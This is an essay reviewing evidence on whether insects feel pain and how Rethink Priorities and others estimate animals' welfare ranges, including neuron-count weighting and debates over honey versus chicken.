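Entomologists used to be fairly sure that insects feel no pain. An influential 1984 review said that insects lack nociceptors, but later research proved this wrong, as Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* recounts.

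*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to adults and juveniles of six insect orders, drawing on more than 350 studies. The table shows how many criteria each group met with high or very high confidence. For comparison, it includes crabs and their relatives, and birds as scientists understood them in 1969.

| Group | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 |
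| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 |
| Crabs, lobsters and relatives | 5 |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants | 4 (5 with a 2024 experiment) |
| Adult butterflies and moths, adult crickets and grasshoppers | 3 or 4 |
| Young flies, young cockroaches, late-stage caterpillars | 3 or 4 |
| Adult beetles, most other juveniles | fewer than 3 |
| Birds, on the evidence of 1969 | 3 |

The review found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because a low score usually means that nobody has looked. Meghan Barrett, an entomologist and co-author of the review, wrote in reply to questions under Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary* (2022) that for most combinations of order and criterion there is very little data or none. An animal can still fail a criterion. Barrett is reasonably confident that the roundworm *C. elegans* lacks integrative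 brain regions, because scientists have mapped every connection between its 302 neurons.

Adult flies and cockroaches, the two top scorers, both meet the four criteria that unconscious people also meet, plus associative learning. Flies also meet the criterion for trade-offs, and cockroaches meet the one for self-protection, which rats can manage without most of the brain. If we exclude everything that unconscious people or brain-damaged animals can do, flies are left with only trade-offs, and cockroaches with no criteria. But excluding all the learning evidence is too harsh, since insects go well beyond simple association. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) describes how fruit flies can link a cue to a shock that comes after a gap, which implies some memory of the cue. In people, this kind of learning seems to need awareness.

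Matilda Gibbons also ran the two best-known experiments on bumblebees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), she and her colleagues let 41 bees, one at a time, choose among four feeders. Two feeders of one colour held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Each bee first fed with all four feeders at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the two that always held 40% to 55 °C.

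When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating cut the share of meals that bees took at the hot feeders from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees put up with the heat. They also learned the feeders' colours. On the first trip they landed without feeding two or three times, but by the last they did so only about once, so they were choosing from memory, which requires the brain.

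The evidence for the trade-off comes from 32 bees and a statistical test that chance alone would pass about one time in twenty-five. Other invertebrates also make trade-offs, including the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans*, on which Gibbons and colleagues cite earlier work. The bees differ in that they weighed remembered costs and benefits. Gibbons and colleagues call this consistent with pain but not formal proof.

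The other experiment tested an old argument against insect pain, that injured insects keep walking, feeding and mating as if nothing had happened. That argument was based on anecdotes. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues studied 82 bees in three groups. They touched one antenna of each bee in the first group with a probe at 65 °C, did the same to the second group with an unheated probe, and left the third group alone. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated probe showed no clear difference in grooming between antennae.

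Over the full 25 minutes, the effect of heat on grooming disappears. Bees groomed a touched antenna for about 18 seconds and an untouched one for about 2, whether or not the probe was hot. So touch makes a bee groom its antenna, and heat makes it do so sooner. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the signal from the burn fades after two minutes, which is plausible because their probe was mild enough to do no lasting harm.

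Similar results have since come from crickets. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026), researchers gave each cricket every treatment, and the scorers did not know which one it had received. According to Rheumatology Republic's *This is what it sounds like when crickets cry*, the crickets groomed for an average of 13.5 seconds after the hot probe, 6.1 after the cool one and 3.4 after neither. *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets*, a conference poster by Taylor (2025), reported that grooming bouts were also longer after heat in a second species, but that only females had more of them.

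Lasting sensitivity after an injury is another sign. Fruit flies normally jump away from a surface at 42 °C, but after losing a leg they jump at 38 °C. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, November 2026) tested for this sensitivity in black garden ants. The researchers cut off or burned the foot of one leg and warmed the ants on a plate. Four days later, ants with an amputation sped up at 36 °C and uninjured ants at 38 °C. Burned ants did not speed up until 40 °C, the opposite of the prediction. When the researchers measured time spent moving instead, both injured groups reacted at a lower temperature than uninjured ants. They accept that the burn method needs work.

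Fischer's most striking example is a Korean experiment in which researchers gave flies the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, and fed them food containing the chemical. The flies rubbed and pulled at their mouthparts, stopped eating, and eventually starved. Drugs that relieve pain or anxiety in people, including ibuprofen, reduced the flies' reactions.

The largest gap in the evidence is on the last criterion, whether injured insects seek out painkillers. Only one study has tested this, and its injured honeybees showed no increased preference for morphine. But insects have no opioid receptors, according to Faunalytics, so morphine may have been the wrong drug.

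### Larvae

Most farmed insects never become adults. Farmers kill black soldier flies and mealworms (young beetles) as larvae, but almost none of the evidence above concerns larvae. The bees at the feeders, the grooming crickets and the ants on the hot plate were all adults.

The experiments on larvae mostly use fruit flies, and mostly show nociception. Larvae given the human capsaicin receptor curl and roll when researchers brush the chemical onto them. After ultraviolet light damages their skin, larvae roll away from milder heat than before, and this change depends on a receptor that is active mainly in the brain. So the response involves more than a local reflex, but nobody has shown larvae weighing harm against food as bumblebees do. Gibbons and colleagues mention a report that hornworm caterpillars turn and touch a pinched spot with their mouthparts, but the researchers who saw this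 did not measure it or compare it with a control.

There is even less evidence on the farmed species. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) describes limited evidence on black soldier flies, mealworms and farmed crickets. Young flies meet three or four criteria, mostly on evidence from fruit flies. Mealworms belong to the lowest-scoring order and are at one of the least studied stages of life. Scores for adults can't be applied to the young, because flies and beetles rebuild much of their nervous system when they become adults.

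Fischer's evolutionary argument is also weaker for larvae. He suggests that pain is most useful to mobile animals that must choose among many opportunities and threats, and a larva that lives inside its food has fewer choices than a foraging bee. Even so, the low score for larvae reflects missing research more than failed tests, and a few well-designed experiments could change it substantially in either direction.

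### The sceptics' case

Sceptics such as the insect biologist Shelley Adamo and the neuroscientist Brian Key accept that insects detect damage and react to it flexibly, but doubt that this makes it likely that insects feel anything. There is no accepted theory of which brains are conscious, so the checklist relies on analogy. It lists what accompanies pain in humans, and researchers look for the same things in other animals. The same behaviour may have a different cause in an animal whose brain has evolved separately from ours for hundreds of millions of years.

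Behavior that suggests emotion can often be explained more simply. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar more readily approached an ambiguous cue, which some scientists interpreted as optimism. According to *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017), a rise in appetite would explain the results just as well.

Theories of consciousness disagree too much to settle whether chickens and insects can suffer. Some higher-order theories, which say that a conscious state is one the creature is aware of being in, may limit consciousness to humans. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker holds that consciousness arises from a simulation of the animal's body in its surroundings, and many animals have brain structures that could run one. Integrated information theory attributes consciousness to nearly everything.

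Fischer draws the opposite lesson from the disagreement. A near-zero probability requires near-certainty that every theory on which insects are conscious is wrong, and nobody can justifiably be that certain. Someone who gives even 10% credence to theories on which bees are conscious should put the probability for bees at 10% or more. This argument is sound, but it rules out only very low numbers and doesn't show that 47% is a better estimate than 5%. Fischer also concedes that the principle of inferring like causes from like behaviour could, without further assumptions, imply that plants and AI language models are conscious.

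Fischer and colleagues also argue from precedent. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds, when birds would have met only three of the eight criteria on the evidence available. If that decision was right, they argue, the better evidence for insects justifies at least some caution now. The precedent is weaker than it looks because Congress excluded birds used in farming and research, which spared the industries that would have paid most. Insect farming would be such an industry today.

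Rethink Priorities puts numbers on the point about ignorance, setting the minimum probability of sentience at 30% for farmed vertebrates and 1% for invertebrates. These minimums are judgements about where doubt becomes unreasonable, not experimental results. Higher estimates are common. A comment under Barrett and colleagues' summary cites Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness for Open Philanthropy, which gave fruit flies probabilities of 10% and 25%. Muehlhauser regarded 25% as closer to his own view.

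Rankings depend heavily on which probability of sentience is used. At the two floors, a chicken is thirty times as likely to be sentient as an insect, but in Duffy's averages it is only three times as likely as a black soldier fly. Adelstein's result, on median estimates, is that honey is 186 times worse than chicken per kilogram. Cutting the bee's probability of sentience from 47% to 1%, while leaving the chicken's unchanged, reduces this to about 4 times and makes honey about half as bad as chicken per serving.

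### What scientists have signed

Nearly 600 academics have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which describes strong scientific support for consciousness in birds but, for insects, "at least a realistic possibility". The signatories consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility. People who disagree don't sign, so the list can't show what share of scientists holds this view, but it does show that taking the possibility seriously is no longer eccentric. Even Adamo takes precautions with the insects in her laboratory.

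On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals sent an open letter to UK ministers, which Veit (2026) reproduces in *Breaking News*. The first signatory is Andrew Crump, who worked on the checklist, the 2022 review and both bumblebee experiments. The field is small, and many of the same people design the criteria, run the tests and campaign on the results, so independent replications such as the cricket study are especially valuable.

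The signatories want a standing process that decides when new evidence should prompt a formal review, but they don't ask ministers to declare insects sentient. They also want existing laws to be consistent. Crabs and octopuses gained legal recognition as sentient in 2022, but the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still doesn't cover them.

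## How Rethink Priorities estimated the intensity of animal experience

If a bee can feel pain, its worst pain might be as bad as a person's or a thousandth as bad, and no instrument can measure the difference. Rethink Priorities tried to estimate such differences for eleven farmed species in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023. It published enough detail for outsiders to see which steps rest on evidence and which on judgement.

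### Choosing the traits

Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* starts from theories about why animals would have evolved feelings. One theory is that a feeling represents how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. Another is that feelings let the animal compare different needs, such as warmth and food, on a single scale. A third is that feelings help the animal learn, because it repeats what felt good and avoids what hurt.

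If any of these is right, an animal that can represent many degrees of danger, make complicated choices or learn quickly may benefit more from a wide range of feeling. The researchers therefore listed over 90 traits that might go with a wider range. They include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour, navigation and reversal learning, which means switching to a new habit when the old one no longer brings a reward.

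These traits are only loosely linked to intensity. A bee might be very good at navigating without feeling anything intensely. Rethink Priorities shares some of the doubts about particular traits, but kept the list broad because nobody has an independent measure of intensity to check them against.

Rethink Priorities counts emotional traits because it gives some credence to the idea that feelings add up, though it doubts that they do. If great pain plus shame is worse than great pain alone, an animal with more kinds of emotion can be worse off. But if great pain drives out all other feelings, the number of emotions an animal has doesn't affect how bad its worst moment can get.

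### Searching the literature

A team of eleven, including two entomologists, two fish welfare researchers and a veterinarian, then looked for evidence on each trait in each species, which took about a thousand searches. They aimed to spend an hour on each search and often spent two or three. When nobody had studied the species itself, they looked for studies of its family and then its order.

Rethink Priorities graded each trait on a five-step scale. Duffy later converted the grades into probabilities for the simulation, treating one grade very differently from the others.

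| Grade | Chance that the species has the trait, as the reviewers meant it | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 75–100% | 75–100% |
| Lean yes | 50–75% | 50–75% |
| Unknown | 50% | 0% |
| Lean no | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| Likely no | 0–25% | 0–25% |

"Unknown" counts as zero, but "likely no" counts as some chance that the animal has the trait, so if the first study of a trait in shrimp finds that they probably lack it, their score goes up. Duffy acknowledges that the zeros probably make the estimates too low for several kinds of animal. The zeros mostly lower the scores of species that scientists have neglected, since the share of traits with any evidence falls from land vertebrates to invertebrates. The gaps in evidence are widest for emotional traits.

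The team also checked its grades for consistency. At first, honeybees got a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C), while pigs got a "lean no". The reviewers had held pigs to a higher standard, so they changed the pigs' grade. New reviewers then rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but never reversed a yes or a no.

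Very few grades were negative. Critics took this as a sign that the estimates are too high, since many animals surely lack many of the traits. Rethink Priorities accepts the point and thinks it might justify cutting the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

### From traits to a number

In each run of the simulation, a random draw decides whether the animal has each trait, using the chances in the table. The program adds up the traits it has, counting the ones the researchers were most confident about five times over. It does the same for humans, who by assumption have every trait on the list. The welfare range is then

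welfare range = f(animal's total) ÷ f(human total)

where f is a formula that varies from one model to another.

Duffy used eight such models. The simplest uses the totals unchanged, so an animal with half the human total gets a welfare range of 0.5. Another cubes them, so the same animal gets 0.125. A third counts only traits tied to pleasure and pain. A fourth is based on the view that more intelligent animals can experience higher pleasures, and it gives pigs a welfare range between 0.23 and 0.49.

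The "undiluted experience" model instead divides an animal's total for traits tied to feeling by its total for thinking, on the theory that understanding softens distress. For example, a dog that watches its owner pack a suitcase can't tell itself that the trip is only for the weekend. Under this model, some simple animals have wider ranges than people. A reader objected that understanding works like a painkiller, and that someone who owns painkillers can still suffer just as much when they don't take them. The objection seems right for a measure of the worst state an animal *can* be in.

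A ninth model sets an animal's welfare range equal to its neuron count as a share of the human count. Rethink Priorities gave all nine models equal weight.

Rethink Priorities then adjusted for how animals experience time. If some animals experience more moments per second than people do, a minute of pain may feel longer to them. One rough indicator is critical flicker fusion, the speed at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Jason Schukraft, a researcher on the project, estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in this way and that the difference matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks the difference. Multiplying these gives 28%, so Rethink Priorities increased the welfare range by 28% for an animal whose flicker rate is twice the human rate.

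The last component is the probability of sentience. Duffy started from estimates that three researchers at Rethink Priorities made in 2019, then scaled them up or down using the ratio of the number of relevant traits the animal has to the number that people display unconsciously. Duffy raised this ratio to the power of ¼ to keep the evidence from moving the estimates too far, but concedes that ½ or ⅙ would be just as defensible.

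For many species, the evidence barely changed the estimate. The estimate for chickens rose from 82% to 88%, and the estimate for bees rose from 45% to 47%. The estimate for black soldier flies fell from 46% to 29%, but the starting figure was borrowed from fruit flies, and the fall is partly due to unstudied traits being scored as zero.

### The published figures

Rethink Priorities published these results in January 2023. They already include the probability of sentience.

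| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
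| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's interval runs from near zero to near the human level, and most of that width comes from differences between the models rather than measurement error. The lowest values come from the neuron model, which puts a chicken at 0.0024 and supplies a ninth of all the draws. Without that model, the chicken's 5th percentile rises from 0.002 to 0.086, while the median only moves from 0.327 to 0.368 (Duffy's own run differs slightly from the published table). More experiments on chickens wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the dispute is over whether to count neurons or traits.

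Where the top end exceeds 1, it comes from the undiluted experience model. One model can matter a lot, as it does for shrimp. The shrimp mean is 0.19, six times the median, and the highest 5% of draws account for at least 29% of that mean. Fischer, who led the project, recommended the medians as placeholders because extreme draws skew the means, although expected-value reasoning calls for the mean.

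The intervals cover uncertainty within the method, but Duffy notes that they don't cover doubt about the method as a whole. The interval for bees is a spread of products, each a possible welfare range for a sentient bee multiplied by a possible probability that bees are sentient, and the published 0.071 is its median. This differs from the spread of a bee's true welfare range, which would have a median of zero because, on Duffy's average of 47%, a bee is slightly more likely to feel nothing than something.

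Comparing whole lives also requires multiplying welfare range by lifespan, so a chicken's welfare range of 0.332 does not make three chickens worth one person. In Rethink Priorities' example, an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 lives 10 years and a person lives 80, so the person has sixteen times the animal's capacity for welfare. By the same arithmetic, a hen that lived two years would have about 0.8% of a person's capacity, so about 120 hens would equal one person.

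Even that figure is rarely the one a donor needs. Donors usually choose between reducing hens' suffering and giving people more healthy years, not between creating hens and creating people, so they also need to know how badly off the hens are.

### Why bees score above salmon

The median estimate for bees is 0.071, higher than the 0.056 for salmon. Rethink Priorities found this ranking implausible but kept it. It worried about bias towards vertebrates, noted that bees are impressive animals and that the two intervals overlap heavily, and saw no way to adjust the scores that wasn't arbitrary.

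Bees have a higher mean score than salmon largely because their probability of sentience is higher. The 2019 estimates didn't include salmon, so Duffy gave them the starting probability for crabs, and they ended up at 45%, just below bees. Dividing each animal's mean score by its average probability of sentience gives about 0.32 for bees and 0.30 for salmon. If salmon were 50% likely to be sentient, their mean score would be higher than that of bees. At 88%, the probability for chickens, it would be about 0.26, compared with 0.15 for bees.

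The result comes from a borrowed number and the rule that unstudied traits score zero, so it doesn't show that bees feel more than fish. Rethink Priorities suspects that carp and salmon score low largely because of a lack of research.

Borrowing also affects the insects that matter most for farming. Rethink Priorities took the starting probability for silkworms from earthworms, and Duffy later explained that Fischer included silkworms to see what the models would imply, not because he thought the method suited juveniles. Fischer had adult insects in mind as the limiting case. The figure for black soldier flies therefore applies to adults, but farmers kill the larvae.

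### The 2024 book

The project's results appeared again in Fischer (2024), in *Weighing animal welfare*, an Oxford University Press volume, with a different mix of models. On its website, Rethink Priorities reports leaving out the Equality Model, which gives every sentient species the same welfare range, because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favor of animals. The difference between the two versions explains why Brobin, writing in June 2026, lists the Equality Model as one of three that the project used, as the book does.

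| | January 2023 table | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Models of traits | eight, one-ninth each | simple additive model, 60% |
| Models of the nervous system | neuron count, one-ninth | neurophysiological model, 30% |
| Equality Model | left out | 10% |

The website version also dropped one model because it had too much missing data and two because they needed further assumptions. The book's neurophysiological model combines neuron counts, neuron density and the number of neurons in brain areas that process sensory information.

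The Equality Model reflects Višak's view, defended in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, that species with different mental abilities have the same capacity for welfare. Rethink Priorities rejects Višak's arguments in a chapter of its book but still gives the conclusion 10% credence in case the rejection is mistaken. As a result, even the simplest species gets a welfare range of at least a tenth of its probability of sentience. For a black soldier fly, using Duffy's 29% probability of sentience, this minimum would be 0.029, or 40% of the book's total figure for the species.

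| Species | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Book, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

A reader found that the book's estimates were almost nine times the 2023 medians for shrimp and almost six times for black soldier flies. The increases are much smaller if you compare means with means, about 1.4 times for shrimp and 1.7 times for the flies. If each animal loses the same share of its welfare range, one chicken's loss equals that of 1.5 shrimp or 5.5 flies by the book's figures, compared with 11 shrimp or 26 flies by the 2023 medians. The reader's list has no figure for bees, and the book has none for larvae.

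Some of the new numbers are hard to believe. Shrimp now have the same estimate as octopuses. A comment under *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* reports that the book puts the probability of shrimp sentience at 40%. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a shrimp, if sentient, has about two thirds of the human range, more than a chicken.

Fischer has said that the team now stands behind only what the book contains, so charities and bloggers who use the 2023 medians are relying on a superseded table. In *New Open Access Book*, he still stands by the broader claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones.

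### Brobin's objections

Brobin cites Adelstein as an example of an effective altruist who trusts these numbers too much. Adelstein has used them to call the Shrimp Welfare Project the most effective charity in the world.

His longest objection concerns the simple additive model, which supplies most of the book's estimate. The model relies on limited research, so a species may score low because nobody has studied it. It also treats traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos can both count as "social" although bonobos surely have far richer social lives. Fischer agreed with both criticisms and pointed out that filling in the missing research would raise the scores of fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower the scores of simple animals. Nobody knows which correction would be larger. If reversal learning were graded on ten levels and shrimp reached only the second,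 for example, their estimate could change significantly.

Brobin also argues that a list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 would widen the gaps, because cleverer animals have a greater number of narrow abilities. I expect that would be true if people built the list by looking for things people can do. But under hedonism a trait only counts if it is relevant to how strongly an animal can feel, and most narrow skills aren't. The lists are also based on humans, who get the maximum score by assumption, so an ability that bees have and people lack adds nothing to the bee's score.

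He also objects to neuron counts because many neurons may handle tasks like arithmetic that have nothing to do with feeling. He thinks using a logarithm or an exponential would change the results enormously. The 2023 version partly allowed for this by including a model that cubes the totals. The objection applies more strongly to the book, which puts 60% of its weight on a plain sum.

Brobin's remaining two objections are that the field is very young and that the researchers made many subjective choices, such as the fivefold weight on favoured traits, the power of ¼, and the 60-30-10 split, which one reader says the book explains in a single line. Fischer accepted all the limitations Brobin listed. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own, and agreed that low confidence is right, but said the alternatives deserve low confidence too.

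That reply is fair, since a person who rejects the table still has to decide how much a shrimp counts, and ignoring shrimp amounts to giving them a weight of zero. But if the models can't be trusted alone, the case for small gaps between species needs other support. Fischer says this support comes from general arguments about hedonism and from a rule for handling ignorance.

### The rule against unjustified differences

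The rule is to assume no difference between species that the evidence doesn't support, so anyone who thinks a bee's pain is much fainter than a person's must give a reason.

Fischer's general arguments make this a sensible starting point for vertebrates. Human abilities have an evolutionary history, and many other animals have versions of them. Much of what sets people apart, such as the variety of their emotions, may do little to make any single emotion more intense. According to Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, replacing hedonism with another theory of welfare would change the gaps between species by less than a factor of ten. It also isn't obvious which species have more intense experiences. Richard Dawkins has suggested that simpler animals may need stronger pain signals because they learn less.

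The rule also has a good practical justification. People eat animals, so they have an interest in believing that animals feel little. If they could apply a discount without defending it, most would choose one that suited them.

As a guide to what is true, though, the rule has a serious weakness, because "no difference" can mean several things. It could mean that each animal has an equal range, or that each neuron contributes equally. A bee and a chicken have the same range under the first assumption, but under the second the chicken's is more than two hundred times as large, using figures of 900,000 neurons for a bee and 220 million for a chicken. Choosing between these assumptions requires a view about what produces intensity, and the rule was meant for cases where we don't have one.

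Data on behaviour can't settle the matter either. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several conclusions. Suppose one animal guards a wound for a minute and an animal of another species guards one for an hour. The second may be in more pain, or its species may simply show the same pain for longer. Researchers can't separate the two explanations, so they have to assume that the animals are alike in some respect before they can compare them. The rule is an assumption of this kind, so no amount of evidence on traits can confirm it.

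The scoring method has the same assumption built in. If 48 traits count equally, an animal that certainly has one of them gets 1/48 of the human total, or about 2%. An additive model can't easily give an answer like one in a hundred thousand, even if that is the true figure. A reader applied one of the 2023 models to bacteria and found that it gave them about 7% of the human range if they are sentient. Fischer replied that the method is for practical questions such as whether to rule out insects entirely, and that it doesn't extend to organisms with an extremely low probability of sentience, though he couldn't say exactly where the limit lies. It's reasonable to limit a model to its purpose, but the same arithmetic also went into the figure for flies, and insects are close to the limit.

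We can also avoid assuming either near-equality or a tiny range. In an April 2026 exchange under *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, one commenter argued that nobody has a theory leading from neurons to welfare, so it would be unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller ranges. Jim Buhler agreed, but replied that we therefore don't know whether a simple animal's range is large enough to matter. I think Buhler is right, because the lack of a theory undermines confidence in small and large ranges equally.

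Rethink Priorities' stated beliefs are more cautious than its table. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it is 70% confident that none of the nonhuman vertebrates in the study has more than double the welfare range of another, and 65% confident that humans and those vertebrates are within a factor of ten. It is only 60% confident that all the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates. The rule has the least support for insects, because their brains evolved separately from ours, and the case for putting insects above chickens depends on applying it to them.

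With Adelstein's assumption about life in the hive and the project's median welfare ranges, honey was 186 times worse than chicken per kilogram. If a sentient bee instead has a hundredth of a sentient chicken's welfare range, and Duffy's probabilities of sentience stay the same, honey is about 4.6 times worse per kilogram. A serving of honey then does only about 60% as much harm as a serving of chicken.

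## Neuron counts, intuition and species membership as other ways to weigh animals

In *Don't Eat Honey*, Adelstein quoted Rethink Priorities' mean estimate for bees, about 15% of the human level. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reacted most strongly. He answered that nobody who had thought about it reasonably could believe a bee's suffering was 15% as important as a person's, and that the figure was many orders of magnitude too high. He had read the research behind it and argued about it for hours, and he suspected that some people accepted such numbers to show commitment to their group.

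When other commenters pushed back, Habryka said he objected to several steps in the argument. He thought that hedonistic utilitarianism was a poor foundation for ethics and that Rethink Priorities' method ignored what scientists know about how brains work. If a bee counts for 15% as much as a person, about seven bees count for as much as one person. He was willing to listen to an argument for that, but he thought it unreasonable to assume it and then tell people to stop eating honey.

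One commenter replied that the part of suffering that makes it bad may be quite simple. If a small circuit produces the badness and bees have that circuit, the rest of the human brain may add language and planning without making pain much worse. As evidence, the commenter said that the complexity of their own thoughts didn't seem to affect their suffering much. They still put bees at about 1% rather than 15%, because they gave some credence to views on which people matter far more.

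Another reader asked whether, if two dozen bees stung a person to death and died doing it, the bees' deaths would be most of the tragedy. A commenter defending the bees said no, arguing that death is bad because it cuts off plans and relationships, which a bee mostly lacks, while pain is bad even without them. The commenter could imagine concluding that cutting off a bee's leg without anaesthetic is as bad as doing the same to a person, while still thinking the person's death much worse than the bee's.

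Introspection is weak evidence for the simple view. A person can notice that a headache hurts as much during algebra as during a nap, but both experiences happen in a brain with 86 billion neurons, and nobody can report what pain is like in a brain with a million.

Habryka's incredulity isn't much evidence either, but he also gave an argument. Video game characters display many of the behaviours on the usual checklists and obviously feel nothing, so he thinks researchers need to know what is going on inside an animal's head. This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone. But behaviour is better evidence of feeling in bees than in game characters, because bees have nervous systems that evolved under some of the same pressures as ours. Habryka preferred to count neurons, which he called a much better basis than Rethink Priorities' method, though still not a great one.

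### Weighting by neurons

The simplest version gives each animal a weight equal to its share of the human neuron count. A more general version raises that share to a power:

weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^exponent

An exponent of 1 means every neuron adds the same weight. Below 1, each extra neuron adds less than the one before, and at 0 every animal counts the same as a person. Above 1, large brains count for more than their share of neurons.

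The table uses 86 billion neurons for a person, 220 million for a chicken and Adelstein's round figure of one million for a bee. Using 900,000 for the bee would lower its weight by 15% at most.

| Exponent | Chicken | Bee | Bees equal to one chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.0034 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.000012 | 220 |
| 1.5 | 0.00013 | 0.00000004 | about 3,300 |

Habryka's "many orders of magnitude" holds if the exponent is 1, which makes the bee's weight about 13,000 times smaller than 15%. With an exponent of 0.5, it is only 44 times smaller. The 15% figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.17, and the other commenter's 1% to about 0.4. Everyone in the thread could therefore accept a neuron formula and still disagree about bees by a factor of thousands.

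The exponent also determines whether it matters how neurons are divided among bodies. Together, 220 bees have as many neurons as one chicken. At an exponent of 1 they weigh the same as one chicken, but at 0.5 they weigh as much as 15 chickens, and at 1.5 a fifteenth of one. Choosing an exponent means taking a position on whether many small minds matter more than one large one, which is most of what people disagree about when they compare insects with chickens.

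Some effective altruists have used the simple version to compare populations. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, calculated that humanity outweighs all farmed animals by about 30 to 1 by neuron count, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*. A donor can't decide what to fund from that ratio alone, since a dollar might improve life for many hens and hardly change a person's.

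### The case against counting neurons

Rethink Priorities commissioned its own report on the question, Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Shriver accepts that weighing animals by neuron count is better than ignoring them, that scientists can measure neuron counts, and that the counts correlate to some extent with mental abilities. But he rejects the three best reasons for thinking that neuron counts track moral weight.

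The first reason for using neuron counts is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and intelligent animals matter more. But neuron counts are an imperfect guide to how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the number of connections, the distances between neurons, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. People also don't generally think a child's pain matters less because the child would do badly on an intelligence test.

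A commenter on Shriver's summary of the report expected the other factors to rise with neuron count, in which case the count would still be a good proxy for processing power. That may well be true, but it only supports a link between neuron count and intelligence, and under hedonism what matters is how intensely an animal feels.

The second reason is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasure and pain. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in one region, but others have linked more pain to less brain volume. After hundreds of brain-scanning experiments in search of a marker for pain, researchers still can't reliably identify pain from a scan. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

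The third reason is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for each ability that matters to its welfare, so more neurons should mean more such abilities. Shriver's counterexample is the bee, which has about a million neurons but plays and can recognise by touch an object it has only seen. He argues that if these abilities are what matter, researchers should test for them directly.

Shriver would keep neuron counts as one factor among several, as Rethink Priorities did in both versions of its estimates. His evidence is strongest against a fixed exponent of 1. It is weaker against the idea that a brain hundreds of times larger can support somewhat stronger feelings, because the human studies compare brains of nearly the same size.

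Another argument for neuron counts can't be tested with brain scans. A commenter imagined two robots in a room, one that hates the dark and another that prefers it. The first runs on one server and the second on a thousand, all doing the same computation as a safeguard against errors. The second robot doesn't report a stronger feeling, but the commenter thought its preference should count a thousand times as much, because it is as if a thousand robots were having the experience. If brains repeat the processing of pain across many neurons in a similar way, larger brains might contain more suffering than their owners can report.

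The analogy works only if a larger brain resembles a stack of copies, and mostly it doesn't, because different groups of neurons do different jobs. Rethink Priorities advised against acting on a related idea, that parts of a brain might have conscious experiences of their own. On standard functionalist theories, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, and a clump of neurons inside a brain is very unlikely to have the right relations.

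In the honey thread, a commenter raised the problem of the cerebellum, which holds about 70 billion of a person's neurons, while the cortex holds about 15 billion. Doctors have described a living patient who was born without a cerebellum and is conscious but has impaired movement. Habryka answered that nobody knows which brain areas are associated with consciousness, and that research claiming otherwise is worthless. If he is right, neuron counting still has a problem, because there is little reason to count all neurons equally without knowing which ones matter.

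The cerebellum affects the comparison between species less than one might expect. A commenter on Shriver's summary calculated the share of neurons in the cortex or its nearest equivalent: 21.5% in people, 27.6% in the wild ancestor of the chicken and 17.7% in honeybees. If an animal's weight is proportional to its neuron count (an exponent of 1), counting only those neurons makes one chicken equal to about 340 bees instead of 220.

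### An exponent of 0.188

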